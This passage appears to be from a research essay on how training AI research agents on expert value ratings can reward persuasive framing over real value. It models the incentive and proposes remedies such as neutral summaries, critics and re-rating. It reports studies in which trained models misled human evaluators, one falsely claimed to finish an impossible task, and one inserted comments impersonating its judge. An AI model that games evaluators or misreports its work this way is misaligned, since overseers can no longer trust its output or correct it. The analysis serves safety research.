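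Suppose a group contains eight outputs that are alike except that four include the extra experiment and four include the rewrite. Ignoring random error, GRPO gives the experiments an advantage of −1 and the rewrites an advantage of 1. The rewrites score only 0.1 higher, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a larger gap would produce the same advantages. Training therefore makes extra experiments rarer.

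In this example, framing improves five times as fast as value, so the reward favours the experiment only if $b$ is less than a fifth of $a$. A larger panel would not help, because averaging reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $b$. Framing is probably also easier to learn, because a paragraph about catastrophic risk fits almost any project, while a control group that one project needs may be pointless in the next.

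The reward can still favour more valuable work. Suppose the value and framing of the agent's outputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. Without random error, the top-scoring output of eight would on average be 0.16 units more valuable than a typical one and 1.18 units better framed. Picking the most valuable output would gain 0.28 units of value, so selecting partly on framing forgoes nearly half the possible gain. Value falls only if framing takes effort away from the research, or if weaker projects are easier to frame persuasively. The experts' scores can reveal over-optimization of a proxy, but they may not reveal this decline, because the framing persuades the experts too.

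### Paying for one task when another matters

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employment contracts, where a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, tying a teacher's pay to students' test scores encourages the teacher to work harder on the basic skills tested, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

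Let $B_1$ be the benefit of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ the benefit of a little more on the unmeasured one. Let $C_{12}$ be the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises its own cost. If the test measures basic skills perfectly, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

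$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Suppose $B_1$ is 1 and the tasks compete strongly enough that $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5. The best bonus is 0.5 if $B_2$ is 1, zero if $B_2$ is 2, and negative if $B_2$ is above 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

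The result assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without a bonus. For a research agent, the rough equivalent is the habits it learned earlier by imitating careful research. Developers who see persuasive framing replacing valuable work could therefore lower $w$, the weight on the value rating, and rely more on those habits.

The comparison is imperfect because the school test doesn't measure creativity, whereas a value rating combines value and framing in one number, so lowering $w$ weakens the incentive for both. A footnote in Holmstrom and Milgrom's article covers a closer case, in which the worker can manipulate the measure. The employer has to weigh the waste from manipulation against the useful work that the bonus encourages.

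The same trade-off appears in the example with the rewrite. Suppose each activity becomes harder the more the agent does of it, so that the agent divides its effort in proportion to the initial returns of 0.2 and 0.3. It then puts 60% of its effort into framing, whatever the weight. Each unit of weight raises value by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and framing by 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. If persuasive framing only wastes effort, some positive weight is still worthwhile. But framing may also mislead people who rely on the research. If each unit of framing does as much harm as losing about 0.13 units of value, the harm cancels the benefit and the best weight is zero.

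### Why value is easier to oversell than quality

Reviewers can check technical quality by looking for a missing control group or rerunning a program. When they judge value, they have to rely more on the claims in the write-up, because they cannot check whether developers will use a method in five years or whether the threat it addresses will ever arise.

Suppose a reviewer combines their own estimate with the author's claim and gives more weight to whichever seems more accurate. If the variance of the error is $\sigma_r^2$ for the reviewer's estimate and $\sigma_c^2$ for the claim, the best weight on the claim is

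$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2}$$

Suppose the reviewer treats the author's claim as having an error variance of 1. If the reviewer's own judgement of quality has an error variance of 0.25, the claim gets a weight of 0.2. If their judgement of value has an error variance of 4, the claim gets a weight of 0.8. Relying on a better-informed author makes sense if the author is honest, but here the author's reward depends on the reviewer's score.

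The same experiment can also be presented as safety research or as ordinary engineering. Suppose an agent finds a way to make a chatbot follow instructions more closely. The paper's introduction could say that this makes the product more useful, or that it reduces the risk of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. A reviewer who scores only quality should give both versions the same mark, while one who scores safety value might give them very different marks.

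The title of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) refers to presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety. The researchers combined the results of dozens of language models on standard capability tests into one score per model, then measured how closely this score tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks for measuring alignment with human preferences had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model.

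Ren and colleagues also set out plausible verbal arguments for and against counting whole areas, such as alignment and machine ethics, as safety research. They concluded that such arguments are an unreliable guide to whether work improves safety separately from capability. Reviewers usually read this kind of argument in a paper's introduction. The correlations show that experts can confuse safety progress with capability progress even when no agent is rewarded for encouraging the confusion. They don't prove that every project in these areas lacks safety value, because they compare whole models rather than research projects.

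### Why the remaining errors are hard to see

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a broader argument about errors in safety research. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and argue that research agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone. The part about human approval runs as follows:

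1. Safety research includes tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one.
2. If developers train agents on human approval of this work, they reward answers that look right to reviewers, whether or not they are right.
3. Errors that reviewers notice lower the reward, so training makes them rarer. Errors that reviewers miss have no such cost.
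4. The remaining errors are therefore mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss, and further review by similar people is unlikely to find them.
5. In most fields, later research or practical experience eventually exposes such errors. In safety research, a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

None of these steps requires the agent to have a hidden goal. Training is enough to select errors that get past reviewers.

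A numerical example shows how large the effect of the fourth step can be. Suppose a batch of research contains 40 errors. Reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each of the 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of catching each of the 20 subtle ones. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 2 and 18. This halves the total and reduces the number that reviewers miss from 20 to about 16. However, reviewers now catch only 18% of the remaining errors instead of 50%, so they miss four or five for each one they find, compared with one before training.

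This kind of selection therefore makes a clean review less reassuring, but it makes the research worse only if some unnoticed errors also raise the score. This is quite likely with a value rating, because leaving out a failed test or exaggerating how widely a result applies makes the work seem more useful. Training would then make such errors more common.

Human researchers also seek approval, and their papers contain errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse for agents because training optimises for approval more strongly than human incentives do. They also expect agents to make unfamiliar mistakes, to produce more work than people can review carefully, and perhaps to use arguments that people cannot follow. The fifth step applies less to experiments on current models, which researchers can repeat and correct.

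### What happens when training rewards approval

There is no published training run on value ratings, so the closest evidence on how training changes framing comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

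In the first task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it with either a general reward model, trained on chatbot users' preferences, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of such arguments. In the second task, another small model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed two simple tests, which stood in for the simple checks that human evaluators usually ran.

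The team then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering tasks and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. All three rewards raised approval substantially but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

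| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It invented more convincing evidence, contradicted itself less often and made subtler reasoning errors. Its incorrect programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often and were harder to read, which made their faults hard to find. Evaluators spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

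As a control, the team also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study shows that training can increase approval without improving the work, even if nobody designs the reward to encourage deception. It is only indirect evidence about value ratings, because the models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had limited time and weren't judging research. Experts with more time might notice more errors. But there is no list of correct answers for safety value, so developers could not measure the gap between approval and correctness as Wen and colleagues did.

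### Persuasion at scale

Language models are already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

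In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. They gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to an AI system than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI system's persuasive advantage probably came from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

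These experiments are only an analogy for research ratings, because the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade members of the public in discussions about politics or charity. Experts reading a technical report may be harder to sway. But the AI systems still outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

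Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared by the time the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months later. Such fading would do little to protect a training run, because the reviewer's first score would already have changed the agent. The results also suggest that a write-up full of claims is particularly risky in a ten-minute review, since the reviewer has no time to check most of them.

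### What reviewers of research respond to

Studies of grant applications are more relevant to research ratings because expert reviewers assess real proposals. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", appeared in successful and unsuccessful applications. Their data included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. On average, about one word in a hundred was promotional.

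Each extra percentage point of promotional words in an application was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The predicted chance of success rose from 11% for the least promotional applications to 21% for the most promotional. The analysis controlled for the applicant's publication record, previous grants, age and gender, and for features of the proposal such as length and readability. A smaller sample of 3,210 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation gave a similar result.

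The strongest applicants may have had more to boast about, so these figures don't show that adding the word "revolutionary" wins grants. The researchers found some support for this explanation, since promotional applications tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, a common measure of novelty. But that measure had no significant association with funding at the Danish foundation, so reviewers were probably not funding promotional applications simply because the words pointed them to novel ideas. The words might still have signalled some other merit, or they might just have persuaded reviewers.

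*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about AI-written research proposals, though not about agents trained on value ratings. Eleven experienced reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing their source. Half were proposals from six language models and half were research papers from 2026. Each document received two reviews.

| Criterion (0–100) | Human papers | AI proposals | Gap |
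|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |

The AI proposals came closest to the human papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. An agent would therefore start training with better writing than ideas. If writing is also easier to improve, the gap between the two could grow.

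The results are partly reassuring, because good presentation didn't stop reviewers from doubting that the projects would work. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 75.0 for presentation and 63.5 for contribution to the field, both well above the human papers, but only 61.7 for expected success. Across the six models' average scores, presentation correlated at 0.97 with contribution and 0.74 with expected success, or 0.88 and 0.21 without the weakest model. Good presentation may raise the contribution score, or better models may be better at both, but six models are too few to tell.

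Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, and some may have marked them down for that reason. They mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work, so bias against AI could have lowered the scores of both groups, though not equally.

### Clear writing and persuasive writing

One reply is that rewarding good writing can be useful, because reviewers cannot judge a project they don't understand. In Baig and colleagues' study, misreadings and confusing text were the main causes of 23% of the disagreements among safety researchers. Peng and colleagues argue that promotional language can help convey the merits of innovative ideas.

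In the model, clear writing makes $a$ larger, while persuasion adds to $f$. Suppose two projects have values of 1.0 and 0.2, and vague writing keeps $a$ at 0.8. They score 0.80 and 0.16. If clearer writing raises $a$ to 1, the scores become 1.0 and 0.2, and the gap widens from 0.64 to 0.80. A persuasive introduction that adds 0.3 to both scores leaves the gap at 0.64. Clearer writing therefore helps the better project more. Persuasion adds the same amount whatever a project's value, so a project that uses it gains an edge over one that doesn't.

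A reward based on approval may favour unclear writing about a weak project, because clear writing exposes the project's faults. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made incorrect programs harder to read, and evaluators approved more of them.

### When every output is equally polished

Another reply is that framing matters only while it varies between outputs. Once the agent writes every introduction equally well, $bf$ is the same for the whole group and cancels out of the advantages, as a harsh reviewer's severity does. Differences in score then reflect only value and random error. On this view, the agent learns to write early in training and spends the rest learning to do better research.

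This is right for aspects of framing that have a natural limit. Once a report has a clear structure, correct grammar and readable charts, there is little left to improve. If the agent has learned to do all this and doing it takes no time away from research, the bias disappears from the ranking.

Claims about importance have no such limit. An agent can write that its method reduces errors in one model, then that it should work in all models, and then that it removes a major cause of catastrophic risk. As long as each stronger claim scores a little higher, outputs still differ in $f$ and training keeps favouring the most extravagant ones. Grant writing suggests that competition doesn't quickly stop this. According to earlier research that Peng and colleagues cite, promotional words in successful applications to the National Institutes of Health rose from about 6,000 per million words in 1985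 to 13,000 in 2020.

Current models already overstate their results. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Exaggerated claims about future safety benefits are harder to check than false claims about completing a task.

Even a temporary common standard of exaggeration can penalise honest outputs. Suppose seven of eight outputs make the same exaggerated claim and score 0.3 more for it, while the eighth is equally valuable but states its limits. Ignoring random error, the honest output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. As honest outputs become rarer, each update pushes against them more strongly. If all outputs exaggerate equally, the exaggeration no longer affects the ranking, but it still gives every reader a false picture of the research.

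Exaggeration stops paying only if reviewers penalise it. Suppose framing changes the score by

$$b\,f - c\,f^2$$

where $c$ measures how sharply reviewers react to claims that go too far. With $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$, the agent gains most at $f = 3$, and all its outputs can settle there. If reviewers can check less and $c$ falls to 0.01, the best level rises to 15, and the extra score from framing rises from 0.45 to 2.25. For claims about how a result will affect AI systems ten years from now, reviewers have almost nothing to check against, so $c$ may be close to zero.

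## Ways to make framing count for less

Persuasive framing raises ratings when reviewers have to rely on an agent's own claims about what its research is worth. Developers can give reviewers more to check, hide the agent's claims from them, or reduce the influence of the ratings. All the evidence so far comes from related tasks, because nobody has published a test of these remedies on an agent trained with value ratings.

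### Rating finished work

Researchers can promise any result in a proposal, but once they finish the project they have to report what they found. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much reviewers' scores change after researchers carry out an idea. They used ideas about language models that experts had already scored, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the papers and code.

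| Criterion (1–10) | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Excitement is the criterion closest to a value rating because it includes expected impact. On excitement, the AI ideas scored 1.25 points higher than the human ideas as proposals but 0.59 points lower as finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria, which shows that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals. The experiment doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse, because the human ideas' final lead was not significant when each project counted once.

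Some of the AI ideas had earned credit for plans that were not carried out. One proposed asking native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer of the paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped a planned human study in this way from six AI ideas and from no human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions, so most of the fall in scores had other causes. Reviewers of the finished papers noticed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned or could not have seen.

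The scores before and after were almost unrelated. For AI ideas, the correlations ranged from −0.32 for excitement to 0.17 for effectiveness. With only 24 ideas, even −0.32 could be due to chance, and noise in both sets of scores pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, a reward based on these proposal scores would have given an agent very little guidance about which ideas would work.

The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours to carry out and about 160 hours to review. An agent that runs its own experiments replaces most of the 4,400 hours with computing time, but it does not replace the reviewing. A review took 52 minutes on average, about five times the ten minutes that Baig and colleagues allowed for a short proposal.

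Finished papers have introductions, which can also frame the work. People wrote the papers in this study, and their pay did not depend on the scores. A trained agent would write its own papers and could leave out failed runs. Reviewers would still have to guess how much a working method will matter.

### Separating the work from its presentation

Developers can give reviewers a standard summary instead of the agent's report. The summary would state the question, the method, all the results (including failed runs) and the known limits. It would leave out the agent's statement of why the work matters, so reviewers would have to judge its importance for themselves. A person or a different model would write the summary from the code and experiment logs.

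The experiment by Si and colleagues offers indirect support. For the second round of scoring, human researchers wrote up every project in the same format, so the AI's prose could not influence the scores, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ones. But reviewers also saw real results for the first time in that round, so we can't tell how much the change of author contributed.

If a human assistant needs 30 minutes to write each summary, 10,000 summaries would take 5,000 hours, three times as long as one expert would need to rate 10,000 short plans. Developers would therefore have to use a model to write most of the summaries.

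The model that writes the summary becomes a new target for manipulation, because the agent's reward now depends on what the summary includes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. An agent could similarly learn to fill its logs and code comments with text that shapes the summary. Writing the summary from raw measurements gives the agent less opportunity to do this.

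A neutral summary also removes honest information. Suppose a reviewer's own estimate of value has an error variance of 4 and an honest author's estimate has an error variance of 1. Combining them in the best proportions gives an error variance of 0.8, so hiding the author's estimate raises the variance fivefold. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that even non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone and confidence, and a summary would remove those clues too. Losing them matters less when the author is an agent in training, because the reward would teach it to sound trustworthy whether or not it was.

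A compromise is to have reviewers rate the work twice, first from the summary and again after reading the agent's case for it. Only the first score enters the reward. If the second is much higher, someone checks whether the agent has pointed out a real benefit or merely argued well.

### Measuring the effect of framing

Developers can estimate how strongly framing affects their own reviewers. In the model $s = av + bf + \varepsilon$, where $v$ is value and $f$ is framing, they need two versions of the same project with the same $v$ and different $f$. They show each version to different reviewers, chosen at random, and calculate

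$$\hat{b} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{persuasive}} - \bar{s}_{\text{plain}}}{f_{\text{persuasive}} - f_{\text{plain}}}$$

If the persuasive versions average 0.5 points more and lie 2 units higher on the framing scale, $b$ is 0.25.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran a test of this kind with detective stories. In each dialogue, one AI speaker accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the correct side's arguments in some dialogues and the wrong side's in others. They added jargon, length or logical fallacies, or made early information dominate, to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Each of 369 people judged one dialogue, and the rewriting shifted their verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

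The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary differences in style probably matter less. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge. Only 30% of participants could identify the altered side, and they were less likely to vote for it (48% against 63%). Warning reviewers about framing might therefore help, although people who notice it may just be more careful judges.

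None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own, which shows how much data such tests need. Suppose developers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The excitement scores of the finished AI projects in the study by Si and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, or a variance of 3.06. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.3, 70% of that variance is error, or 2.14. With one reviewer for each version of a project, the number of projects needed is

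$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2.14}{0.5^2} \approx 135$$

That means 270 ratings, which would take about 45 hours for short plans or 236 hours for finished papers at that study's average pace. Detecting a 1-point difference would take only 34 projects and 68 ratings. Using different projects for the two versions would raise the 270 ratings to about 386, because differences in quality between projects would no longer cancel out.

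Developers need both $a$ and $b$ to tell whether the reward favours framing over research. They can estimate $a$ by changing the work instead of the wording, for example by removing an important control experiment. They can then compare review forms or panels and choose the one with the lowest ratio of $b$ to $a$.

The estimate applies only to the kinds of persuasion in the test. If developers subtract points for promotional words, the agent can learn to persuade without them. Developers should therefore repeat the test during training and have the current agent write the persuasive versions.

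### Adding an opposing argument

An agent's write-up presents only one side, so a second model, the critic, can argue against it before the expert gives a score. The idea comes from debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them.

Early results on debate were mixed. AISI cites OpenAI experiments from 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Tests in 2022 found that short debates did not improve human judges' accuracy, while a 2023 study found that debate helped judges more than hearing a single advocate when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result directly relevant to research write-ups, in which judges who heard only one side agreed more often with stronger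 advocates and became less accurate.

More recent experiments with human judges are encouraging, because accuracy improved after a debate but not after a single advocate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after hearing one advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advocate changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

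The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for those who reported at least 75% confidence. Developers could therefore give more weight to scores from confident reviewers, as they might after the discussions in TASTE.

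The same debates did not reliably help language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A critic that helps experts may therefore not improve the accuracy of the proxy that scores most of the agent's work.

Having an opponent doesn't cancel the effect of framing either. In the detective stories, the other side always had a chance to reply, and the rewritten arguments still gained votes. The experiment had no version without an opponent, so it doesn't show whether debate reduced the effect.

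A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics with model judges on programming and logic problems. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping it from approving wrong answers, and later rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them.

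Today's critics may not meet the first condition when they judge overall value. In TASTE, even the best model matched safety researchers' preferences less often than other researchers did. Developers should use critics for narrow tasks, where they are more likely to beat a busy expert, such as finding an earlier paper with the same idea or a claim that is inconsistent with the logs.

During training, the agent can also learn to get past a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore trained the critic together with the agent and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected the agent's answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with this critic and stayed near that level. Without a critic, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the agent's reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. In preliminary tests, critics that did not train alongside the agent did no better than no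 critic.

The critic also learned to persuade. At first it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Even then, it tended to quibble over ambiguous wording, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations. These were mathematics problems with definite answers, and an invented objection to a claim about future safety would be much harder to expose.

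Experts who read the same critique may make the same mistakes. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made the scores more accurate, or it may only have drawn the reviewers' attention to the same points.

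*EduPanel* (2026), a study of ratings for teaching videos, offers a way to tell the difference. Twelve experts score the videos alone, then score them again after seeing an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers have changed by at least two points. Developers could plant false criticisms in the same way and count how often experts lower their scores because of them. They should also have experts check each real criticism for correctness, importance and evidence, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does, because a critique with bad reasoning can still lead to a reasonable score.

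A 150-word critique takes less than a minute to read but longer to check. If each critique adds five minutes to a review, 10,000 reviews will take about 830 more hours.

### Rating the work again later

Framing should matter less once other people have tried to use or repeat the research. Developers could ask experts to rate a project when it is finished and again a year later, when the experts would also see a record of what had happened since the first rating.

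An agent can learn little from a score for something it wrote a year ago, but developers can use these later scores to correct the first scores of newer projects. Suppose projects with plain write-ups average 3.4 at first and 3.2 a year later, while projects with promotional write-ups fall from 4.0 to 3.2. The promotional projects fell by 0.6 points more, which suggests that the writing added about that much to their first scores. Developers can subtract this amount from the first scores of similar projects. The correction is always a year out of date, and by then the agent may have found a different way to impress reviewers.

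People are more likely to follow up research that sounds important, so framing can also determine which projects are checked. Developers can avoid this by choosing projects to replicate at random and paying for the replications. If each takes about 100 hours, like the projects in the study by Si and colleagues, 50 replications would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three person-years. Other agents could do some of this work, but they may make the same errors as the first agent.

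Some mistakes take far longer than a year to discover. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using projects that have already ended. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on completed research whose results are too recent to appear in the agents' training data. An agent could write up the early stages of such a project, and developers could compare reviewers' scores with the actual outcome. The reviewers must not know the outcome either, which is hard to ensure in a small field.

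### Limiting the pressure

The remaining approach leaves reviewers open to persuasion but gives the agent less reason to exploit it. One way is to cap the rating's contribution to the reward. Suppose an honest report would score 3 and an exaggerated one 5. With a cap of 4, exaggerating still raises the reward, but by one point instead of two. A cap also has the same drawback as a threshold, because a project that deserves a 5 gets no more reward than one that deserves a 4.

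Developers can also keep the ratings out of the reward. They could train several agents on outcome rewards, have experts rate a sample of each agent's work without knowing which agent produced it, and keep the highest-rated one. No agent receives a higher reward for impressing a reviewer. Or they could train one agent and use the ratings only to decide when to stop, as with the expert checks on a proxy. Both uses need far fewer ratings than training on them does.

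The drawback is that the agent never learns directly from the experts' judgement, which was the reason for collecting value ratings. If none of the agents chooses important problems, selecting the best of them will not help much. Kenton and colleagues expect training against a critic to hold up better than constraints on the reward as agents improve, because the critic improves too, but their experiment did not compare the two.

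Selection also optimises against reviewers, though more slowly than training. Choosing one of eight agents conveys at most three bits about what the reviewers like, and ten such choices convey at most 30. Training on 10,000 comparisons conveys up to 10,000 bits, so it can fit the reviewers' weaknesses in far more detail.

The effect still builds up if developers keep selecting. Suppose the eight agents vary in value and framing as much as the eight outputs in the earlier example, where picking the top score gained 0.16 units of value and 1.18 of framing. If developers make eight new variants of each round's winner, with the same spread, ten rounds gain 1.6 units of value and 11.8 of framing. A team also selects in this way, though less visibly, when it changes its training method after every disappointing check and keeps whatever raises the ratings.

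Developers can slow agents' adaptation to a panel of raters by looking at the ratings less often and by reserving a second panel whose scores aren't used to choose between agents. If the first panel's scores rise from one version to the next and the second panel's do not, the agents have probably adapted to the first panel. But if both panels come from the same small field, the same framing may persuade both.
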